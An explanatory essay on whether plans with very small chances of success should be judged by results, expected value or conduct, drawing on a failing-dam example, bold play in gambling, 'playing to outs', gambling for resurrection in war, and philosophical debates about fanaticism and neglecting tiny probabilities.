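# Judging a plan by its results or by its conduct when success is very unlikely

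## The question and the terms it needs

People who face a probable disaster can rank plans by how much each raises the chance of a good outcome, or by the worth of acting that way even if the disaster still comes. The two rankings tend to agree when success is likely, because careful and honest work is usually also the work that succeeds. They are more likely to differ when success is very unlikely, because almost every plan then fails and the differences in chance look too small to care about.

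The modern form of the question comes from an April 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of artificial intelligence. He put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI near zero and proposed that people aim for "dignity" rather than survival, with dignity measured by the log odds of survival.

An invented case makes the comparison easier. A town of 10,000 people lies below a failing dam. If the dam holds, everyone lives; if it bursts, everyone still in the valley dies. As things stand, the chance that it holds is 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand. The town has time and crews for one of four plans:

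- Plan 1 is steady repair, which raises the chance to 0.2 percent.
- Plan 2 is an untested scheme. Its author puts the chance of success at 5 percent. A careful estimate is 0.05 percent, which is worse than having no plan, because the scheme takes crews off other work.
- Plan 3 is to tell the town the truth and leave a record. The odds stay where they were.
- Plan 4 takes five people out of the valley for certain and does nothing for the dam.

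### Outcome, prospects and conduct

Suppose the town picks steady repair and the dam bursts anyway, killing 10,000 people. Someone looking back could judge the plan by that outcome. They could instead judge it by its prospects when the town chose it, which were better than with no plan because repair doubled the chance of survival. Or they could judge people's conduct, such as whether the crews worked honestly, whether officials admitted how bad the odds were, and whether anyone stole the pumps.

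The outcome is a poor guide to whether the town chose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some philosophers accept that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Others find this absurd and judge whether an act is right by the consequences that were likely or foreseeable at the time.

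Decision analysts side with the second group. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, hold that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, and they quote the psychologist Ward Edwards as saying that "A decision is therefore a bet". People still grade decisions by their results, which is the outcome bias of the title. Baron and Hershey do allow that an observer who does not know what the decision maker knew may take a bad result as some evidence of bad thinking. At odds like the town's, a bad result is almost no evidence. On average, 998 of 1,000 such towns that repair their dams drown, compared with 999 of 1,000 that do nothing new, so an observer who learns only that the dam burst learns almost nothing about which course the town took.

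Poker players use the word "resulting" for calling a decision bad because it lost a hand. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transport officials, cites the players' reasoning that the right play often loses, but a player who sticks to right plays comes out ahead over many hands. The town has only one attempt, so anyone who says it should choose the plan with the best prospects needs a reason that holds for a single attempt that will probably fail.

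A good choice can end badly whether "good" refers to its prospects or to the conduct it involves. The outcome therefore cannot settle whether Plan 3, which leaves the odds alone, could ever be a better choice than Plan 1, which improves them. John Stuart Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, judges the act separately from the person. He argues that someone who saves another from drowning does right whether the motive is duty or the hope of payment, and that the motive bears on the person's worth. Mill considered a sacrifice "wasted" if it neither increases happiness nor tends to increase it. By this standard, a failed rescue that had real prospects was not wasted, but a town that drops the repairs for the sake of Plan 3 makes a wasted sacrifice unless the truth does somebody some good. Defenders of conduct reply that the way people act can count in favour of a plan as well as in favour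 of the people.

How far apart these positions are depends on what counts as a consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a consequentialist may hold that knowledge is good in itself and false belief bad in itself. On that view, Plan 3 is very likely to achieve something good, because it gives the townspeople a true picture of their situation whether or not the dam holds. Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be expressed as a ranking of consequences. If so, the whole disagreement might seem to be only about terminology. The disagreement remains clear if "success" means only that the good outcome at stake happens, here the survival of the town, and "conduct value" means the worth of acting in a certain way, apart from any effect on the chance of success.

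### Probability, odds and expected value

Theorists differ over whether a probability, a number from 0 to 1, measures a person's degree of belief, an objective chance in the world, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the mathematics works with any of these readings. The third is the most useful for judging plans. On that reading, the chance of success is the probability that the good outcome happens if people follow the plan, given the evidence at the time of choice.

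Plan 2 shows why the reading matters, because its author sincerely believes in the 5 percent. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms for this kind of case. An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe were true. Judging a plan by its prospects means judging it in this second sense. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. If the right plan is the one that saves the most lives in expectation, the author who picks the scheme does wrong in the evidence-relative sense but not in the belief-relative sense. If the scheme turns out to be the only thing that would have held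 the dam, picking it was not wrong in the fact-relative sense.

Odds are another way of writing a probability. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of university course notes, defines the odds of an event as the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). The odds of rolling a four with one die are 1 to 5. The town's odds of survival are 1 to 999, or about 0.001001, which is close to its survival probability of 0.001. Odds and probability are nearly equal whenever the probability is small.

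Log odds are the logarithm of that fraction. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each added bit doubles the odds. Even odds are 0 bits. Steady repair raises the town's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which moves its log odds from about −9.96 bits to about −8.96, a gain of one bit. The same change in probability makes a larger difference in log odds when the probability is near zero. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 50.1 percent also adds a tenth of a percentage point, but it gains only about 0.006 of a bit. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, the step between one in a hundred and one in a million is about 13.3 bits, while the step between 11 percent and 10 percent is about 0.15, although the two steps are nearly equal in ordinary probability.

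Expected value treats those two improvements as equal. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV(plan) = Σ P(outcome, if people follow the plan) × V(outcome)

The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the calculation with two charities. One is certain to save one life. The other has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, so it saves ten in expectation, though 99 times in 100 it saves nobody. If the value of an outcome is the number of people alive at the end, the calculations for the dam are as follows.

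| Plan | Chance that the dam holds | Expected survivors | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new plan | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| 1. Steady repair | 0.2% | 20 | 10 |
| 2. Scheme, author's estimate | 5% | 500 | 490 |
| 2. Scheme, careful estimate | 0.05% | 5 | −5 |
| 3. Truth and a record | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Evacuation of five | 0.1% | 15 | 5 |

(The gain from the evacuation is strictly 4.995, because the five had a one in a thousand chance of living anyway.)

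Repair has a higher expected value than evacuation, ten lives to five, even though evacuation is certain to save its five people and repair decides whether the town survives only once in a thousand times. Expected value and chance of success are separate measures. Evacuation adds five expected lives but doesn't change the town's chance of survival, so a ranking by chance of success alone puts it level with Plan 3.

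The scheme is the best or the worst of the four plans, depending on whether the town uses the author's estimate of 5 percent or the lower estimate of 0.05 percent. A careful estimate already allows for the possibility that the author is right, so averaging it with the author's figure would count that possibility twice. An overall chance of 0.05 percent leaves room for at most a 1 percent probability that the true figure is 5 percent, since 1 percent of 5 percent is 0.05 percent. Even a little more weight on the author's figure could change the decision. If the town gave the 5 percent figure a 4 percent chance of being correct, and the lower figure the remaining 96 percent, the scheme would gain nearly 15 expected lives and beat repair.

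The table also depends on how the outcomes are valued, because an expected-value ranking reflects how much better one outcome is than another as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a walker faces a 60 percent chance of rain. Staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, and leaving it behind 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, which keeps their order, leaving it behind has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. Counting every life in the town as one unit is a natural start. But someone who thinks it matters a great deal that at least a few people survive to remember the town will rate the evacuation higher, and someone who counts the loss of the whole community as a further harm will rate the repairs higher.

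### Three meanings of dignity

The word "dignity" has several meanings, and they support different plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, English writers before about 1830 to 1850 mostly used it for high rank. In law and politics it now mainly means an unearned worth that all human beings share equally, as in the "inherent dignity" of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. All 10,000 people below the dam have the same amount of this worth, however they face the flood and whichever of the four plans officials choose. It can still give officials a reason to choose Plan 3, if respect for people of equal worth includes telling them that they are probably about to die.

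Dignity can also be a way of bearing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates composure, for example under insult or duress, from integrity, which is living up to standards of character and conduct. The philosopher Michael Rosen treats the two as one strand. People can achieve or lose this kind of dignity. The philosopher Suzy Killmister calls it personal dignity when the standards are their own and social dignity when the standards are their community's. A repair crew might think it shameful to leave the dam while their neighbours think it foolish to stay. Leaving would then damage the crew's personal dignity but uphold their social dignity. Most of what people mean by dying with dignity is dignity in this sense, and so is much of conduct value.

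Yudkowsky measures dignity in points, each equal to one bit of humanity's log odds of survival, so a plan earns points only by raising the chance of success. In the town example, steady repair earns about one point. Plan 3, telling people the truth and leaving an honest record, earns none, although it is the most dignified of the four plans in the ordinary sense of how people bear themselves.

### Standards and procedures

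A standard specifies what makes one plan better than another, and a procedure is what a person thinks about while choosing. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, made this distinction to answer critics who found utilitarianism impossible to apply, arguing that they confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where physical laws govern the flight of the ball but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. A closer parallel is investment, where total return is the standard but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and stop trying to pick winners.

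The town's engineers could judge plans only by the chance of survival and still do better work by thinking about today's leak, or about how they would like people to remember them. Conversely, someone who values trying well for its own sake may have to spend the day thinking only about how to hold the dam, because a half-hearted attempt would not count as trying well. What people think about while they work is therefore weak evidence of the standard they hold. Advice to think about dignity may help people work well even if survival is the only thing that makes a plan better.

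Utilitarians often recommend procedures other than calculation because people miscalculate. Plan 2's author, for example, gave a figure a hundred times higher than the careful estimate. Critics object that a standard no longer guides people if they set it aside when they choose. The usual reply is that people still use the standard to pick a procedure and to revise it as they learn more. The town council might adopt a rule that no scheme goes ahead on its author's own estimate. It could defend that rule entirely by the lives it expects the rule to save, without asking the author to think differently.

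## Choosing the plan that most raises the chance of success

Someone who cares only about whether the good outcome happens can rank plans by a short formula. Let p₀ be the chance of success without the plan and p₁ the chance if people follow it. Let V be how much better success is than failure, and C what the plan costs, in the same units as V. Then:

Gain from the plan = (p₁ − p₀) × V − C

For the town below the failing dam, V is 10,000 lives. Steady repair raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, so its expected gain is ten lives before subtracting costs.

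### What "hopeless" leaves out

The formula uses the starting chance only to calculate how much a plan raises it, so the town would have just as much reason to add that tenth of a point if the dam had an even chance of holding. People who call a plan hopeless often mean only that it will probably fail. Steady repair probably will fail, but this rule doesn't count that against it. If they mean that the plan would change nothing, that is a valid objection, because the gain is then zero and any cost makes the plan a net loss.

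Poor odds limit how much a plan can add. If the chance of success is only 0.2 percent under a plan, the plan cannot have raised it by more than 0.2 percentage points. Effort spent on a very unlikely goal therefore often does less good than the same effort spent elsewhere. Success can be valuable enough to make up for this, though philosophers dispute whether an astronomical value justifies pursuing a goal at any chance, however small.

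C should include the other uses of the effort. Repairing the dam is better than evacuating five people. But if the same crews could get 15 people out of the valley, evacuation would be better, at nearly 15 lives compared with ten for repair. A town that followed the rule would then give up on the dam.

The town has to repeat the comparison as the work goes on, because the most useful repairs usually come first. Suppose that the first week of repair adds 0.06 percentage points to the dam's chance of holding, the second 0.03 and the third 0.01, which would save six, three and one lives on average. If the crews could instead evacuate two people in any week, they should repair for two weeks and then switch. They would stop repairing even though the dam's chance of holding had nearly doubled, to 0.19 percent. The two weeks already spent shouldn't affect the choice, since nobody can get them back.

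### Why long odds can favour bold plans

A person who wants the best chance of success, and doesn't mind how badly the plan fails, will sometimes choose a plan that looks reckless. The classic proof is in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. They studied a gambler who must reach a fixed sum through repeated bets at unfavourable odds and can stake any part of what she has. Her best strategy is "bold play", which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

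Suppose a roulette player has 10 units and needs 80. On an American wheel, a bet on red wins on 18 of the 38 pockets, or about 47.4 percent of the time, and pays an amount equal to the stake. Under bold play she stakes 10, then 20, then 40, and must win all three bets. Her chance of reaching 80 is (18/38)³, or about 10.6 percent.

She could instead bet one unit at a time until she has either 80 units or none. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, gives the formula for this "timid play". It uses the ratio of the chance of losing a bet to the chance of winning it, here 10/9:

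Chance of reaching 80 from 10 = ((10/9)¹⁰ − 1) / ((10/9)⁸⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.0004

That is about 0.04 percent, or 1/260 of the chance with bold play. The same formula gives the results for fixed bets of other sizes.

| Stake | Chance of reaching 80 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit each time | 0.04% | 189 | 189 units |
| 2 units each time | 1.0% | 87 | 174 units |
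| 5 units each time | 5.3% | 22 | 109 units |
| 10 units each time | 8.4% | 6 | 62 units |
| Bold play | 10.6% | 1.7 | 28 units |

The last column explains the others. On average the casino keeps one nineteenth of every unit that the player stakes. She finishes with either 80 units or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final sum divided by 80:

Chance of success = (10 − average total staked ÷ 19) ÷ 80

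She has the best chance if she bets as little money in total as possible on the way to her target. Small bets lower her chance, even though they feel safer, because she makes so many of them that the casino takes nearly everything. No strategy can give her more than a 10/80, or 12.5 percent, chance of success. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a chapter of an online probability course, derives this limit for all games of this kind that don't favour the player. She would reach it only if the casino had no advantage.

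To prove that bold play is best, a mathematician only has to check that no player gains by departing from it for one bet and then returning to it. If the player stakes 5 of her 10 units and then plays boldly, for example, her chance of success falls to 10.3 percent. Some smaller bets do as well as the bold one. A player with 30 units who stakes 10 and then plays boldly has the same 34.2 percent chance as one who stakes all 30.

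The case for bold play depends on the bets being unfavourable, however distant the target. In *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) consider a game in which each bet wins 60 percent of the time and a player with 100 dollars wants 200. Betting everything at once gives her a 60 percent chance. If she stakes about a tenth of her money each time, she succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, after an average of 45 bets. One-dollar bets are safer still but take an average of 500. Even a player who has one unit and needs 80 does better with small bets at these odds, succeeding about a third of the time with one-unit bets and about 4 percent of the time with bold play.

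A deadline can make large bets necessary, because a player with one bet left must stake the whole amount she still needs. Poor odds are therefore no reason for a group to gamble if steady work improves its position and it has time for that work.

Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why betting the maximum can also be a mistake if the casino limits stakes. Suppose that, in the roulette player's units, the limit is 24, she has 39, and each bet is very unlikely to win. If she stakes 24 and loses, three wins in a row take her from 15 to 30, 54 and 78, just short of the target. If she stakes 23 and loses, three wins take her from 16 to 32, 56 and 80, which reaches it. Chen and colleagues, in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, report that when the target rises after every bet, bold play is still best for even-money bets, but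 not always for bets with other payouts.

The roulette player also gets nothing for falling short. If she could keep whatever she had left and cared only about the amount, she would do best not to play, since she has 10 units now and would have 8.5 on average after bold play. Bold play would be worthwhile only if she also valued reaching 80 for its own sake, at more than about 14 units beyond the money.

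Finally, she knows her odds exactly, while the town doesn't know its own. If the town adopted the untested scheme on the principle that desperate situations call for boldness, it would halve its chance of survival.

Sports teams face a similar choice, and Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, works out how much of its average score a losing team should give up for a wider spread of results. With many plays left, the team should choose the strategy with the highest value of

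Z = (team's average final score − opponent's average final score) ÷ √(sum of the variances of the two scores)

For a team that expects to lose, Z is negative, and a larger variance brings it closer to zero. In one of Skinner's examples, a basketball team makes half of its two-point shots and 30 percent of its three-point shots, against an opponent that makes 55 percent of its two-point shots. Shooting only threes instead of only twos lowers the team's average score by 10 percent and raises the variance by 90 percent. The switch improves the team's chance of winning once it is behind by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession. If the team is 20 points behind and each side has 20 possessions left, switching to threes increases its expected final deficit from 22 points to 24 but roughly triples its chance of winning, from about 0.02 to about 0.08 percent.

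### Playing to outs

Skinner also describes an American football team that can choose among three plays. A run gains three yards 90 percent of the time, a short pass gains ten yards 25 percent of the time, and a long pass gains 50 yards 2 percent of the time. The run gains the most on average. But a team that needs 50 yards in four plays can gain at most 12 yards using only runs, or 40 using only short passes. Only the long pass gives it any chance, about 7.8 percent over four attempts.

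Card players would call the long pass the team's only "out", an unlikely event that would still let a losing player win. Wizards of the Coast's *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015) teaches players of the card game Magic: The Gathering to "play to their outs", using a 2006 match between Craig Jones and Olivier Ruel. Jones was well behind when he drew Char, a card that deals four damage to a creature or a player. The obvious move was to kill Ruel's best creature, but Ruel had only seven life, according to Snyder's *Char To The Face*, and Jones used Char on Ruel instead. Jones then drew Lightning Helix, which deals three damage, and won. The draw was luck, but MTGGoldfish's *Epic Moments in Professional Magic* credits Jones for the decision that allowed that draw to win the game.

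The technique follows from the maximising rule. Let A and B be two moves and let s stand for one way in which the unknown cards could fall. Let W be 1 if a move wins in that state and 0 if it loses. Then:

P(win with A) − P(win with B) = Σ P(s) × [W(A, s) − W(B, s)]

States in which both moves win, or both lose, don't affect which move is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones had 40 cards left and four of them could deal the last three points. Firing Char at Ruel would then win 10 percent of the time. Using Char to kill the creature would have given him one more turn, but he would have needed two damage cards in two draws, a chance of less than 1 percent. In most of the remaining cases he would have lost either way, and losing more slowly was no better. Jones could choose the better move without believing that the right card would come. Planning as though a hoped-for event had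 already happened is a different habit and has its own dangers.

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) recommends the technique to people trying to prevent human extinction from AI, partly because Ladish finds it more motivating than dignity. Several readers objected that nobody can identify every out in real life, as a Magic player often can in a game. People may mistake a false hope for an out, or ruin a real one they never noticed. In the dam example, the one in a thousand chance of holding may come from many things that nobody has listed, such as a storm that turns away or a wall that is stronger than it looks, and the crews' ordinary work may keep some of them possible. The untested scheme gives up part of that chance for the one out its author can see.

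One of these readers added that if the threat might be milder than it looks, ordinary good play usually works better than relying entirely on one particular event. Another expected that if a hundred people each relied on a different event to succeed, they would interfere with one another.

Ladish answers that people who have no outs must start by looking for some. We can use the rule to put a value on that search. Suppose a survey of the dam has a 2 percent chance of finding a repair that would raise the chance of survival to 20 percent. The survey then adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival, or 40 expected lives, which is four times as much as steady repair adds. If the town cannot do both, it should do the survey first.

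A critic replied that the advice then amounts to learning more about the situation, and that talk of outs should be dropped. Such talk adds nothing to the formula as a method of ranking plans, but it still helps against the common error of spending the last resources on delaying a defeat when only a win has any value.

An out can also improve the chance of success too little to justify the hardship it involves. In many games the worst win is better than the best loss, but another reader pointed out that life may be different. A drastic action might be worth a great deal of hardship if it improved humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points, but might not be if the improvement were only 0.02 points.

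### When failure has degrees

Some failures are worse than others, and bold plans look better than they are when people ignore this. Suppose the town could blast open an emergency spillway. This would raise the chance that the dam holds from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, saving 20 lives in expectation. It would also expose a village of 500 people, who are otherwise safe, to a 10 percent risk of drowning, an expected loss of 50 lives. The expected loss is larger than the gain, but a town council that counted only its own people would still choose the blast.

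Political leaders can be in the council's position during a war. Political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a leader who is likely to lose office takes a large risk, or prolongs a losing war, in the hope of a reversal. The leader may have little more to lose from a worse defeat, while soldiers and citizens have a great deal. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models this as a problem of controlling a head of state who knows more about a foreign conflict than the public does. Voters cannot tell directly whether the leader is adventurous or timid, and their response to this uncertainty gives some leaders a reason to take risks.

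Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders can have such a reason even when nobody hides anything. Their leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of half of a group of n people. The result of the war, x, runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and in the simplest case each person supports the leader with probability x. The leader's chance of staying in office is then about

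Φ[√n × (x − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 people and a certain result of 0.3, that chance is about 0.2 percent. An even gamble between 0 and 0.6 has the same average result for the country but raises the leader's chance to about 46 percent. A leader whose expected result is already good has the opposite incentive and avoids risk.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. By the end of 1916 German leaders expected to lose a long war and feared that a peace without gains to reward the population would bring down the monarchy. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but they would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power. When he asked where the country would stand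 if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty replied by asking what he expected in the autumn if Germany had not used its submarines. The leaders approved the campaign on 9 January 1917.

Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign made both victory and total defeat more likely, without improving the result Germany could expect on average. British leaders had less need to gamble because they expected to win and could offer working-class people the vote.

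The German records support much of this account. The military leaders privately expected war with America, and General Erich Ludendorff, who favoured the campaign, doubted the navy's promises. The records are weaker evidence that the leaders gambled to save themselves, because a government that thought defeat would ruin the whole country might have made the same choice.

Comparisons between leaders help separate the two motives. Prorok's doctoral dissertation contrasts leaders whom the public holds responsible for a war with leaders who can more easily escape blame. If personal punishment drives the gamble, the leaders held responsible should prolong losing wars and make fewer concessions, and their wars should end more often in major victory or total defeat. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) reaches a related result. In its model of how leaders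 keep supporters loyal, democratic leaders generally avoid international disputes but gamble when their risk of removal is unusually high.

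## Whether a tiny chance of a vast good counts in full

Under the maximising rule, success can be valuable enough to make up for any odds against it. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this reasoning to argue for work against existential risks, such as human extinction. On a cautious estimate, about 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, quotes this conclusion and expects most people to find such reasoning extremely counterintuitive. A donor who followed it would choose this undetectable reduction in risk over saving a million people from malaria.

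### How expected value leads to fanaticism

Philosophers call the general thesis fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it by comparing a certain value v with a gamble that gives a value V with probability ε and otherwise nothing. Fanaticism is the thesis that for any ε above zero, however small, and any finite v, however large, some finite V makes the gamble better.

Anyone who ranks options by expected value, and thinks that outcomes can be good without limit, has to accept that any chance ε of a good V, however small, is better than a certain good v if V is large enough. The gamble's expected value is ε × V, which is more than v whenever V is more than v/ε. If v is one life and ε is 1 in 10³⁰, any prize above 10³⁰ lives is enough. Value has no limit if, for example, each extra happy life adds the same amount however many people already exist. If value had an upper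 limit L, no gamble with a chance below v/L could beat v.

A maximiser can rarely dismiss a huge estimate by doubting it, because the doubt would have to be nearly total. Bostrom's numbers may be too high because people who survive this century may face similar dangers in every later one, an objection Tarsney discusses. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six per century, humanity could expect only about five more centuries after this one. With 10 billion lives per century, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would be worth about 500 lives instead of 100 million. But even a 0.1 percent chance that later centuries are safe, and that 10¹⁶ people live, brings the figure back up to 100,000.

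### A chain of small trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

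| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, yet someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features:

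- A reckless theory ranks the last ticket above the first. Recklessness is their word for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- A timid theory rejects some trade along the way, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in the chance.
- A non-transitive theory approves every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It gives up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

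If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. The argument would also work with a figure smaller than 0.1 percent, because the devil could offer more trades in smaller steps.

Most people who choose timidity explain it by an upper limit on value. Once an outcome is worth nearly as much as anything can be, ten times as many years of life adds almost nothing. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) compares two options that depend on a fair coin. The first creates a vast number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If the value of the first number of lives is already close to the limit, the extra headache outweighs all the extra lives. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe in,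 since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less because many others have already suffered.

### Distant events that nobody can affect

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events far away or long ago. The argument relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that few decision theorists dispute. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

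*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version, which works as follows with numbers added. On Earth, one option saves a life for certain and another has a 1 percent chance of saving 101 lives. Someone cautious prefers the certain life. Now include a distant planet that nobody on Earth can affect. If the gamble on Earth would pay off, the planet has no happy lives. Otherwise it has some number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. The chances for the two places together are:

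| Option on Earth | Total of 1 life | Each total from 2 to 100 | Total of 101 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain life | 1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Gamble | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1% |

Taking the gamble shifts a hundredth of a percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else. This makes it better by stochastic dominance, so the cautious person has to reverse their choice because of a planet they cannot affect. The same argument can be made for any chance above zero by using larger numbers.

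In this example the planet's fortunes depend on the same event as the gamble, but Wilkinson gets the same result for independent events, provided that the uncertainty about the planet's fortunes is wide enough. Someone who refuses a long shot when they know how well life went in ancient Egypt must accept it when they are sufficiently unsure. They would have to gamble today even though they could know that enough research would change their mind, whatever it found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

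Tarsney replies with a case in which distant events do seem relevant. A black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years, and humanity can build only one of two designs of escape ship. Each design works only if a particular theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. If the theory behind Design 1 is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the theory behind Design 2 is true, humanity is probably alone. The two designs are equally likely to save humanity, but Tarsney still thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, because some civilisation is then very likely to survive somewhere.

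The case is persuasive for someone who cares whether there is any intelligent life at all, but less so for someone who values each life equally and cares only about the total, which is the view Wilkinson assumes for most of the argument.

### Gambles that are better than all their prizes

Fanaticism has strange results of its own. In the St Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the prize is 2ⁿ, here counted in happy lives. The expected value is

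½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore rather have a ticket for the game than any prize the game can give. Tarsney shows that other fanatical rankings have the same problem. A fanatic can always name a prize so large that a small chance of it beats the previous prize for certain, and a list of such prizes makes a game of this kind.

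This makes a fanatic easy to exploit. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the fanatic has a ticket for a version of the game that gives one extra life whatever happens. Once they see the result, they will pay $100 to exchange it for a new ticket to the ordinary game, because any finite result seems worse than a ticket. They can foresee this, so they pay $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange, even though they could have kept their result for nothing by refusing every offer.

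Similar games raise a problem for the idea that a ranking should never depend on uncertain events that nobody can affect. An inferior game gives one life fewer than the St Petersburg game at each stage (1, 3, 7 and so on). If distant events don't matter, two ordinary games, one here and one on a distant planet, must be better than two inferior ones. But the same two coins can decide both inferior games. Someone flips a dime until it lands heads, which takes n flips, and flips a penny once. If the penny lands heads, the inferior game here gives 1 life and the distant one gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. If it lands tails, the two results are swapped. Each inferior game still has the same chances of each result, but together they always give 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives, as many as two ordinary games played with the same dime. The two pairs are therefore equally good, which contradicts the conclusion that the ordinary pair must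 be better.

Defenders of fanaticism can limit it to gambles with finitely many outcomes, or to independent events. They can also say that infinite games are a poor guide to finite choices. Philosophers have not settled whether such limits are principled or only convenient.

### Treating small chances as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the game, suggested that people should neglect very small chances. According to Kosonen, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should do this, while Nicholas Smith argues only that they may. Smith reasons that people cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any usable rule needs a margin of error around zero. Monton points out that each person lives only once, so someone who spends a lifetime betting on one-in-a-trillion chances will almost certainly get nothing, whatever the average payoff over endless repetitions would be.

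People who support ignoring very small chances disagree about where to draw the line. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because sensible people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and allows people to differ within reason. Kosonen points out that no line removes all the choices people object to. With Monton's line, a chance of exactly 1 in 2 quadrillion still counts in full, so however large a certain good is, a big enough prize at those odds beats it.

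Chances also depend on how finely one describes events. The dam has a one in a thousand chance of holding, but an engineer could divide that into 20,000 different ways of holding, each with a chance of 1 in 20 million. A town that ignored each of these because its chance was below Buffon's line would conclude that the dam cannot hold.

Yoaav Isaacs and other critics object that people who ignore small chances violate dominance. A free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is clearly better than no ticket, yet someone who treats the chance as zero has to call them equal. They could use small chances to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Suppose that humanity has a billion years left on Earth, that people ignore any result with a chance of 2 percent or less, and that they can choose one of two space programmes:

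| Chance of the event | Lifespan with Programme 1 | Lifespan with Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is never worse than Programme 2 and is sometimes better. But it has only a 2 percent chance of giving 5 billion years, so people ignore that result and value the programme at about 1.03 billion years. They do count Programme 2's 4 percent chance of giving 2 billion years and value that programme at about 1.04 billion, so they choose it even though it is worse.

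A more careful method, tail discounting, ranks a plan's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end. It can avoid the problems of fine description and dominance, but people who use it can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. If someone combines several gambles into one, a chance that was large enough to count can become too small, so they may value the combination differently from the separate gambles.

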